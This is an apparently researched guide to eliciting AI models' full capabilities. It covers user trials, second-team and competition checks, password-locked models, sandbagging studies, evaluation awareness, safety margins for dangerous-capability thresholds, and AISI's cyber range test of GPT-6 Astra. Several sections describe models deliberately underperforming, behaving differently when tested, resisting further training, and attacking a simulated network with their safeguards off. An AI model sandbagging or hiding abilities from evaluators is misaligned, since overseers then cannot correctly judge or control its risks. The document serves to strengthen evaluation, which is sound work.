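| User trial | Highest, especially for practical work | Participants may act differently from real users, and the results age |
| Replayed prompts | Low, if suitable prompts exist | Misses how people adapt to a new model and what they do with its replies |
| Simulated users | Low | Usually too high, sometimes too low, and with too little variety |
| Basic prompt alone | Lowest | Assumes that people give all the information and use the answer |

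An online trial can cost less than people expect. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Writing the scenarios, building the chat software and paying doctors would add to that. An eight-week laboratory trial costs far more, but no cheaper method can measure practical work.

The number of participants a trial needs depends mostly on the smallest difference worth detecting. Pairing results lets prompt comparisons use fewer answers, but it is harder with people because they remember tasks they have already done. With separate groups and scores near 50%, a trial needs about 390 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point uplift. It needs more if each person gives several answers, since a skilled user will tend to do well on all of them.

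For a product in regular use, the best plan is usually to run one good user trial and check the cheaper methods against it. If replayed prompts or simulated users roughly reproduce the trial's results on each kind of task, the team can use them to compare later versions of the model. A match on the overall average is not enough, because errors on different tasks can cancel out. The team should repeat the trial after any change that affects how people use the product, such as a new instruction telling the model to ask questions before giving advice.

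A team that can't run a trial should report the basic-prompt score as the model's own performance and state that the user gap is unknown. No standard correction exists for estimating it. In one trial, the gap was over 60 points for one medical question and 12 for another, and it was negative elsewhere.

### How far old results apply to current models

The models in these user trials are now more than a year old, and those in the medical trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better or whether the user gap will grow. The results from *ChatBench* suggest that both may happen. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama. If the same proportion held for a newer model, a 10-point improvement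 in its own score would raise users' scores by 2 to 4 points and widen the user gap by the other 6 to 8. This estimate is rough because it comes from one pair of models tested on exam questions.

Some of the causes persist in newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha et al., 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, using vague opening messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". Each model was tested on four cases, and in 9 of the 12 combinations the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Adding an instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced this to 0 of 12.

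The instruction changed the order of the conversation more than its content. In one case, the vital fact was that a vomiting patient took insulin for diabetes. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Hua and colleagues ran each combination once and used scripted patients, so their test shows that the problem still occurs but not how often it affects real people.

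Newer products can also make serious mistakes when they receive the relevant facts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports on 960 of the tool's responses to cases written by doctors. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. These errors lower the direct score, so they are not part of the user gap. Real users who leave out symptoms could get even worse advice.

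Users may also get better results now than in the trials because they have had more practice with chatbots. The image study suggests that people adapt to a better model within a single session. Participants in the medical trial had at most two scenarios to learn from.

The causes of the old user gaps are therefore a better guide to current models than the sizes of those gaps. An evaluator can start by replaying the first messages from the medical trial, using Bean and colleagues' published data, and counting how often a new model asks for the missing symptom before it gives advice. The old problem remains if the model rarely asks, but if it usually does, only a new trial can show whether people answer the question and act on the advice.

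## Checking whether tuning found the model's full ability

A tuned score is a lower bound on the model's full ability, because the team may have missed a better prompt. To estimate how much they might have missed, evaluators can ask a second team to beat the score, hold an open competition, or check whether users have found better prompts after months of public use. They can also test their methods on a model with a known hidden ability to see whether the methods reveal it.

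### Why a tuned score is a lower bound

Let P be all the prompts that the stated kind of elicitation allows, such as every wording that doesn't contain the answers. The ceiling is the highest score that any of them would get, so

ceiling = max S(p) over all p in P ≥ S(e)

This holds for true scores, but a measured score can be too high by luck. The chemistry team's tuned prompt scored 78% on 200 held-out questions, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors leaves 73%, so the team can be 95% confident that the ceiling is at least that high. The results don't rule out a ceiling as high as 100%.

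However many prompts fail to beat a team's best one, an untried prompt could still beat it and show that the model is more capable than the team measured. Suppose one in 1,000 prompts of the kind people write would clearly beat the team's best. If the team tries 60 at random, it has a 94% chance of missing all the better ones. If 1,000 users later try one prompt each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find a better prompt.

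A flat effort curve has the same weakness. The chemistry team's curve stayed level from 960 to 1,200 calls, but the team tried only one revision in that range. A longer level stretch could mean that the model has reached its ceiling, that the search is stuck, that the validation set is too small to detect further gains, or that the model is holding back.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers well with the prompt it receives, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it answer well. If the task is to translate French words, a prompt asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary is not. Showing that a model lacks an ability is therefore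 hard, because someone may still find a reasonable prompt that works.

Redwood Research describes elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on performance. A tuned score is an upper bound only if no one relevant to the evaluation will get better performance from the model than the evaluators did. The simplest way to test that assumption is to have a second team try to get a higher score.

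### A second team

The second team should be people who took no part in the tuning. They need the same model, tools, inference budget and marking rule as the first team, or a higher score may have nothing to do with the prompt. They should also write their first prompts before seeing the original one, or they may only refine it.

A second team has sometimes beaten a published score by a wide margin. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, give two examples from computer security. In the first results on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 test, the success rate was 5% for exploiting buffer overflows, a common programming flaw, and 24% for advanced memory corruption. Google's Project Zero then reached 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On another test, InterCode-CTF, the highest published success rate with GPT-4o was 40%. Palisade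 Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, raised it to 92% in five weeks.

These teams changed the whole agent, so the gains don't show what better wording alone would have added. Petrov and Volkov also chose the examples to show that evaluations can underestimate models, and a team that fails to beat a score has little reason to publish. The examples therefore show how much a first team can miss, but not how often this happens.

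If the second team finds no improvement, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's effort and the size of the test. With 200 held-out questions, the team could easily miss an improvement of 3 or 4 points. The report should list the second team's hours, prompts and model calls beside the first team's.

### An open competition

A competition brings in people with more varied ideas. In March 2025, Palisade and the training company Hack The Box held a contest in which AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 security challenges, each by finding text hidden behind a flaw. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges. The fastest of the four ranked 20th among 403 registered teams.

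Petrov and Volkov chose the difficulty so that one of their own agents would solve about half of the 20 challenges, and the results far exceeded their expectations. However, that agent solved 14, so the challenges were easier for it than planned. The best agents solved 19, which was 25 percentage points more than that agent, rather than the 45 it would have been if that agent had solved half. Palisade's other entry, the commercial programming agent Claude Code with a prompt for such contests, also solved 19, so Palisade could have found most of the improvement by trying a second agent itself.

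More hours of work did not reliably produce better results. One outside team spent about 500 hours building its agent, and another spent 17 hours adapting existing ones, partly by rewriting prompts to stop the model from guessing. Each team solved 19 challenges. The difference in effort might have mattered more on a harder test.

A larger contest later that month gives better evidence for bringing in outsiders. The best outside agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, while Palisade's best solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with other machines, which Palisade had not built its scaffold to handle.

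The prizes totaled only $7,500, but prize money doesn't guarantee that skilled people will enter. Palisade invited nine security startups to the first contest and none took part, although another startup applied without an invitation. A score may therefore go unbeaten only because few skilled people tried to beat it. Open contests are also a poor choice for tasks that would be dangerous to publish.

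### Looking back after months of public use

After a model's release, far more people try prompts on it than any contest could attract. Evaluators can check an old score by rerunning the test with prompts these users discover, as long as the model version, held-out tasks and marking rule are still the same. Evaluators should also write down a prediction of the new score when the model is released.

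For example, the chemistry team might predict that no change of wording will raise its 78% score by more than 5 points within six months. Six months later, it collects published prompts for similar questions, compares them on the validation questions and runs the best one on the held-out questions. If that prompt scores 86%, the prediction was wrong. After several such checks, the team knows roughly how much ability its first measurements tend to miss, which can help it set safety margins.

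The team has to read the collected prompts, because a prompt that contains test answers would make the old score look too low. It also has to exclude tools that didn't exist when it made the prediction, unless the prediction covered them. The team can't run the check if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

Public use reveals some abilities better than others. Millions of people may have looked for better ways to get a model to write code, but very few for better ways to get it to identify chemical compounds. What users discover also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, though it can still change how people use the model.

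### Models with a known hidden ability

In the last check, researchers hide an ability in a model and then test whether an elicitation method recovers it. Greenblatt and colleagues call such a model password-locked.

1. The researchers choose a capable model and a much weaker one. In most of their tests, Greenblatt and colleagues used a capable model with about seven times as many parameters as the weak one.
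2. They train the capable model on two kinds of example. If the prompt contains the password, the example shows a strong answer. If it doesn't, the example shows an answer from the weak model.
3. They score the trained model with and without the password. The difference is the hidden ability.
4. They apply an elicitation method without using the password, and score the model again.

The share of the hidden ability that the method recovers is

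(S(elicited) − S(locked)) / (S(password) − S(locked))

A model can be trained to perform worse unless its prompt contains a password. If it scores 20% without the password, 60% with it, and 30% with a new prompt that lacks it, the new prompt has recovered 10 of the 40 percentage points, or a quarter of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested further training rather than prompts. For writing code, solving maths problems and finding mistakes in code, training on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 solutions worked little better than four. MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution.

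Training on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password. This shortfall matters when a model may be better at a task than anyone who could write solutions for it. Evaluators can instead let the model attempt problems and reward correct answers. This method recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on maths, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

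Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password, so evaluators may not need solutions to the exact task that worries them. But training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective at unlocking the others.

### Prompting against further training

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with further training as ways to recover a model's hidden ability. It tested password-locked models and a more resistant kind, called circuit-broken models, whose internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could recover the hidden ability of both kinds. On a programming task, only further training recovered it in the circuit-broken models.

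In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on four of the same models, two base models and two trained to follow instructions. One prompting method put five solved examples in the prompt, and the other wrote the first words of the model's answer. The training methods used a small number of correct answers to change either all the model's weights or only a few parts that seemed to behave differently when the model underperformed.

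| Model | Five examples | Answer begun | All weights trained | Selected parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Password-locked, instruction-following | 51.4% | 50.3% | 17.8% | 51.6% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 60.8% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-following | 28.1% | 25.4% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

Prompting clearly beat ordinary training on the password-locked models. This fits the MMLU result, since a few multiple-choice answers may be too little to train on. Training only selected parts of the models recovered much more ability from the same number of answers, so ordinary training did poorly because of the method and not because the models lacked the ability.

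Testing with only one kind of prompt can underestimate a model's ability. The circuit-broken base model scored 27% when prompted with solved examples, and a team that tried nothing else might have concluded that the model knew little. Writing the start of the model's answer for it raised the score to 61%.

In both of these tests, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind version at the AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless given a password. A second team of three or four people had to find out which ones.

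The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' replies, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, but judged only one of the five models correctly. Cedar, one of the underperforming models, gained less from the prompts than two ordinary models did. The team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

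The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct solution showed that Cedar was underperforming, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that training on one solution from the relevant test would also have restored the performance of Oak, the other underperforming model. Training on a different test, or only to stop refusals, restored performance much less reliably.

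Further training can also teach a model something new. On a security test, training raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Training also raised one ordinary model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider training more useful for removing underperformance than for proving that a model was hiding something.

Models deliberately trained to hide an ability are most useful for exposing bad methods. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, its failure on another model is poor evidence that the ability is missing. Success is harder to interpret, because a password is a simple rule for when to show an ability, and another model might underperform for reasons that depend on its situation in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained many of the hidden abilities directly,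 which may make them easier to find than abilities a model picked up by chance.

In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The researchers also warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they didn't try to make the models resist it. A password reveals only what the model could already do with the right prompt, so these tests don't show what new tools might add.

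### When the model holds back

Prompt tuning relies on the model trying to do well. A sandbagging model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Clearer instructions may not help it, because it already understands the task.

Niyigaba and colleagues also studied ordinary models that they had told to answer badly. Five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Training all of Mistral-24B's weights on a few correct answers raised its score to 68%. An evaluator could have deleted the instruction to answer badly, but a model that had learned to underperform during training would have no such instruction to delete.

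A prompt may also lower the score by making the model suspect it is being tested. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed on purpose more often when researchers made them more aware of being tested. On programming tasks, however, the models wrote in their reasoning that they would do badly but then produced correct code. Evaluators can check for this effect by comparing the model's score on the tuned prompt with its score on a version that reads like an ordinary request.

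Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found signs inside the model that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. These audits looked at behaviour, not ability, and cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed what the model did, so the 43% can't be converted into points missing from a benchmark score.

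Evaluators may also find it harder to notice when a model deliberately performs below its ability. They can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Further training may not bring out the model's full ability either, since *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that some models can resist it.

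Given this evidence, an evaluator shouldn't rely on prompts alone when the stakes are high. Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on correct solutions to the same kind of task as the test, which requires access to the model's weights or a training service. None of the evidence shows that current models commonly hide their abilities on ordinary benchmarks.

### What each check can establish

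A score passes the first three checks if nobody clearly beats it. An elicitation method passes the last one if it recovers the hidden ability.

| Check | Cost | What a pass establishes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second team | About as much as the original tuning | Other skilled people found nothing clearly better with the effort they recorded | Whether both teams overlooked the same idea |
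| Open competition | Prizes, organisation and the entrants' time, which ranged from 17 to about 500 hours for two of Palisade's entrants | Several different approaches failed to beat the score | Whether the most capable people entered |
| Look back after release | Few model runs, but months of waiting and continued access to the old model | No published prompt that the team tested was clearly better | Whether someone has a better prompt in private, or will find one later |
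| Known hidden ability | Training a locked model and trying to unlock it, which took up to 240 person-hours in the blind test | The method can recover an ability hidden in this way | Whether the model under evaluation has an ability that is harder to reach |

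## Using the gap in dangerous-capability assessments

A developer or government that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually wants to know whether the model is below the threshold at which it would need stronger safeguards. If the test wrongly puts a dangerous model below the threshold, the developer may release it without those safeguards. The opposite error leads to unnecessary safeguards and delays for a harmless model. Evaluators generally consider the first error much worse, so they need a figure that the model's real ability is unlikely to exceed. A tuned score alone can't provide this, because it is a lower bound on that ability.

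Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the model is above the threshold. Treating the model as dangerous is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p is above 5%. Asking for 95% confidence that a model is safe therefore roughly amounts to assuming a ratio of 19. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, the ratio is probably much higher.

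### Two kinds of bound

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The evaluator first chooses a measure of risk, such as how many hidden flaws a model would insert into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a similar task that is safe to run, elicits the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit for the original measure. During elicitation, the evaluator replaces an unknown attacker or an untrusted model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

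In human-bounding elicitation, the stand-in is a red team, a group that attacks the system on the developer's behalf. It tries to get as much from the model as any human adversary could by prompting it, building a scaffold or training it further. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the stand-in is a version of the model prompted or trained to perform the dangerous task as well as it can. This version is meant to bound what the model might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

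The same prompts and training methods can serve both purposes, but each argument can fail while the other holds. A skilled red team may learn little about a model that deliberately underperforms. A model that always performs as well as it can may still become more dangerous when attackers build better tools for it.

### When a bound on human attackers holds

A red team's results bound what human attackers could do with a model if the team is at least as capable as those attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to use the model. The comparison has to cover relevant skills as well as hours of work, because a hundred programmers would be a poor substitute for one trained virologist.

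The bound can remain valid when new elicitation methods appear. The world's open-source developers are collectively more capable than any red team, but they publish their methods, so the red team can use those methods too. If the model runs only on its developer's secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict the model if its score rises too far.

Once the weights are public, the developer can repeat the test but can't recall the copies, so the original evaluation would have had to allow for every elicitation method that anyone might later invent. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

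The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on a simulated 32-step network attack. AISI had not tuned the open models for its tests and said the results might slightly understate their best performance. A test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, $1,000 would buy about 840 attempts, far more than most evaluators make.

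### When a bound on the model's own behaviour holds

A developer can try to bound what the model itself might do by prompting a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. According to Redwood Research, the developer must list the ways the model might underperform, show that helpful-only training removes most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely.

Reluctance to cause harm is fairly easy to remove, because it appears on many training tasks. Sandbagging is harder to remove, because a model could limit it to the few tasks that matter most. A model may also underperform because it imitates people. For example, if asked to fool a program that detects harmful behaviour, it may write what a person would write instead of working out what would succeed.

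A developer can look for signs of sandbagging in the pattern of scores. A model that sandbags on a few tasks may score below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy questions while passing hard ones. These signs are useful only when the developer can predict what the scores should look like. If a model sandbags on many tasks, training is more likely to remove the behaviour. Redwood Research also argued that models of the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, but that argument is weaker now that models more often recognise tests.

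The alternative is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, so that training can correct it. Suppose a developer trains the model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model sandbags only on secretly cooperating with other AI systems, and that is one of the test tasks, the training may have no effect on the sandbagging.

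Training on human demonstrations has another limit, since the model may do better with methods people don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. Rewarding success lets the model find such methods, but the model could avoid trying the ones that work. To counter this, the developer can tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does. Tests on password-locked models can show whether training recovers a known hidden ability, but not whether it would recover one that nobody has observed.

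### Matching effort to the actor

How much elicitation a human-bounding test needs depends on who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious actors by elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, but doesn't divide them into levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes several kinds of actor, from people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to teams backed by leading states. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes falls between these.

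The last column of this table applies AISI's three differences to these actors. It is a suggestion, not a published standard.

| Actor | Likely resources | Elicitation to match |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a basic technical background | Public tools, little money, limited ability to judge answers | Plain and published prompts, ready-made scaffolds and a trial with novices |
| Well-funded group | Subject experts, months of work, millions of dollars | Prompts tuned with experts, a custom scaffold, a large inference budget and further training |
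| State | All of these, plus large-scale computing and perhaps stolen weights | Probably more than an outside evaluator can manage |

Novices do not need to write good prompts themselves. If one skilled person publishes a prompt or scaffold, thousands of others can copy it, so a test of what novices can do with a model should include the prompts and scaffolds that are already public. Testing real novices is still necessary because they often get worse results with the model than it gets alone.

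If the evaluator can't match a state's effort, the red team's result doesn't put an upper limit on what the state could do. The developer then has to add a larger allowance, rely on keeping the weights secure, or treat the model as above the threshold.

The inference budget should also reflect what an attacker would pay. METR's example protocol sets it to at least twice the cost of the human labour the task requires. For a task that takes a specialist eight hours at $100 an hour, the model would get at least $1,600 of computing.

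### Adding a safety margin

Even a well-matched test needs a buffer between the measured score and the danger threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* gives three reasons: the lab may have elicited too little of the model's capability, it may want months of warning, and elicitation methods may improve.

METR's protocol shows how to include the margin in a decision:

1. Decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. METR's example is less than 1% over a developer's lifetime, which may mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale.
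2. Estimate the lowest score at which a model could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and set the threshold from it.
3. Elicit the model's abilities on practice tasks, then score it on the test tasks.
4. Raise the score to allow for later changes, such as a number of months of further elicitation or training.
5. Compare the adjusted score with the threshold for the action the developer wants to take.

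The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to allow for further training by anyone who downloads them. If it plans to build a larger model, it has to ask whether it could safely possess that model.

METR also has a rule for chance variation in results. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator must either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below it, with a statistical correction for the repeated testing.

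METR expresses the score as a length of task, which makes the margin easier to interpret. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering times four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's success rates on all the levels gives a number L, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, the model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five easiest levels and on none at harder levels. L is therefore 3.34 and the horizon H is 1.7 hours. If further elicitation added 0.5 to L, H would double to 3.4 hours.

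METR offered only one threshold of its own in 2024. It considered a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely for models with a horizon below one hour, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Leading models now complete much longer tasks, so evaluators can no longer use this threshold to clear them.

### A worked case

Suppose a government institute tests whether a model can carry out the steps of a network attack. It has set the danger threshold at 50% of 240 held-out tasks (the numbers in this example are invented).

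| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Score with the basic prompt | 22% |
| Score with the tuned prompt | 34% |
| Upper 95% confidence limit for the tuned score | 39% |
| Allowance for later elicitation | 12 points |
| Upper limit plus allowance | 51% |

The total is above 50%, so the institute treats the model as dangerous. With an allowance of 10 points, the total would be 49% and the model would pass. The decision changes at 11 points, and the test itself doesn't determine whether the allowance should reach that level.

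The elicitation gap is also 12 points, so the institute has in effect assumed that later work will add as much as its own tuning did. The tuned score already includes the gap, so the institute doesn't add it separately. If the institute had tested only the basic prompt, the upper limit would have been about 26%, and the same allowance would have brought the total to 38%. That total would be too low, because the allowance is meant only for improvements made after tuning.

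More tasks would also help. With 1,000 tasks and the same tuned score, the upper limit would be 36.5% and the total 48.5%, low enough to pass. The institute should choose the number of tasks before it sees a score, or correct for adding more afterward.

Adding the whole allowance to the upper limit is deliberately cautious. Suppose the 12 points consist of an expected gain of 7 and another 5 for uncertainty. Chance in the test and uncertainty about later elicitation are largely independent, and both are unlikely to be at their worst together. Combining them gives

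34 + 7 + √(5² + 5²) = 48.1%

This total is below the threshold. Both rules are defensible, but they lead to opposite decisions, so the institute has to commit to one in advance. The simple sum is safer when the 5 points for uncertainty are a guess.

### Evidence for the allowance

The most direct evidence is how much earlier models improved after their tests. Suppose the institute retested five of them after a year of public use and found that their scores had risen by 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14 points. Adding the average gain of about 7 points would give a total of 46%, and adding the largest would give 53%.

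Because missing a dangerous capability is the more serious error, the institute should look at the high end of past gains. Even the largest may be too low an estimate. If the new model resembles the five earlier ones, there is a one-in-six chance that it will improve more than any of them did. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 earlier models. Few institutes have tested that many in a comparable way, and METR's GPT-4 experiment is only a single case.

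An effort curve provides another estimate. If each doubling of effort was still adding k points when tuning ended, then

allowance = k × log₂(attackers' effort / evaluators' effort)

With k at 3 points, an allowance of 12 points covers attackers who put in sixteen times the institute's effort. If the institute has good reason to expect no more than eight times, the allowance falls to 9 points and the model passes. The formula assumes that attackers use the same kinds of method as the institute, so it can't predict the effect of a new tool or training technique. Similarly, if a second team fails to beat the tuned prompt, that supports a smaller allowance for wording, but not for tools or training.

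The allowance also depends on how long the decision will stand. If the model stays on secure servers and the institute retests it every three months, the allowance needs to cover only those months and the time it takes to respond. If the developer publishes the weights, the allowance has to cover an indefinite period. The same test scores can therefore justify offering the model as an online service but not releasing its weights.

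### What company policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven companies whose policies cover elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. By comparison, twelve policies cover accountability. A policy can mention elicitation without setting how much evaluators must do, and Anthropic's has become less specific over time.

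Anthropic's earlier policy included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between its models and a danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with requirements to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how later advances would affect the results. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to determine a precise buffer.

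The company had also struggled to meet the old rules. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. The evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushing the elicitation.

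Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, contains no elicitation procedure in its main text. It calls for strong arguments that the risks are contained, and for Risk Reports every three to six months that include capability evaluations and the reasoning behind the conclusions. Readers therefore have to check the report on a particular model to find out how hard Anthropic tried to elicit an ability. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, required by law, with a tiered system for evaluating capabilities. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also have commitments under its safety chapter.

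Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches Critical, the highest cybersecurity level, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Asking whether a level can be ruled out is the right test when underestimating a model is the more harmful error, because evaluators then assume the model may have reached the level when the result is uncertain.

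A fixed requirement such as 1% of compute is easy to check, but it may be far too much for one test and too little for another. Matching the adversary's elicitation effort makes more sense, provided the developer publishes its own effort so that outsiders can tell how close the match was.

### The GPT-6 Astra network test

In December 2026, AISI published a test that shows how much an evaluation's conditions limit its conclusions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help, although AISI had not planted a way in.

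*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. The models began on a separate machine with access to the network but no login details. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research division. AISI gave them only this goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

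Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so with 95% confidence its true success rate under these conditions is above 78%. Chance is therefore a minor concern compared with how these conditions differed from those of a real attack.

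| Condition | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Overstates what ordinary users could do, but suits an attacker who has removed or bypassed the safeguards |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI responded to incidents | Overstates success against an actively defended network |
| A router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines | Overstates success from the intended starting point |
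| One Windows security feature was off, and the updates dated from before September 2026 | Overstates success against fully protected systems |
| A better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have helped | Understates what a skilled attacker could achieve |

Safeguards can make a large difference. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates can't predict how often an attack like the one on Zero Energy would succeed, because an attacker can reword a refused request, but a long attack needs many requests to get through, and the attempts may alert the company.

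The missing defenders probably matter too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on every network attack challenge but on only 52% of evasion challenges. Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy's missing defences may explain part of the difference between this finding and AISI's.

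According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the part of the definition about new attacks on well-protected targets, since the models received only a goal. The router fault let the models skip the first stage, which weakens the evidence that they could carry out the whole attack. AISI could test this by fixing the router and repeating the runs.

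GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence than the Astra models' successes, since it might have succeeded with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the failures can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe when a skilled attacker uses it.

### Whether worst-case elicitation exaggerates the risk

Testing a model with expert prompts, no safeguards and no defenders can represent a kind of attacker who hardly exists. Real attackers may lack skill or money, and they would still have to turn a dangerous answer into a weapon. In the laboratory trial with novices, access to leading models did not significantly improve their practical work. Each cautious assumption may be reasonable, but together they can produce a much higher risk estimate than any one would alone.

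A simple calculation shows the strength and limit of this objection. Suppose an attacker needs skill, money, a way around the safeguards and a poorly defended target, and has a 30% chance of having each. If the chances are independent, only 0.8% of attackers have all four, but that is still about eight people among 1,000 attackers. The true number could be higher, because attackers with money can often hire skill. The most capable attackers matter more than the typical one when a single success could be catastrophic.

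Worst-case elicitation is therefore the right basis for claiming that a model is below a danger threshold. Its results are a poor guide to how much harm the model will cause, because that also depends on how many people try to misuse it, what materials they can get and how well their targets are defended. Evaluators should estimate these factors separately, where others can check the estimates, rather than allow for them by prompting the model less carefully, which could hide the ability they are looking for.

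False alarms are still a problem, and if cautious tests put every model above the threshold, they no longer help anyone decide. METR therefore suggests that a developer whose model crosses an early threshold should often pause and build better evaluations before paying for expensive safeguards. But it warns that developers will be under pressure to design the new tests to give the result they want, so independent experts should examine both the tests and the results.

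## Choosing and reporting scores for deployment decisions

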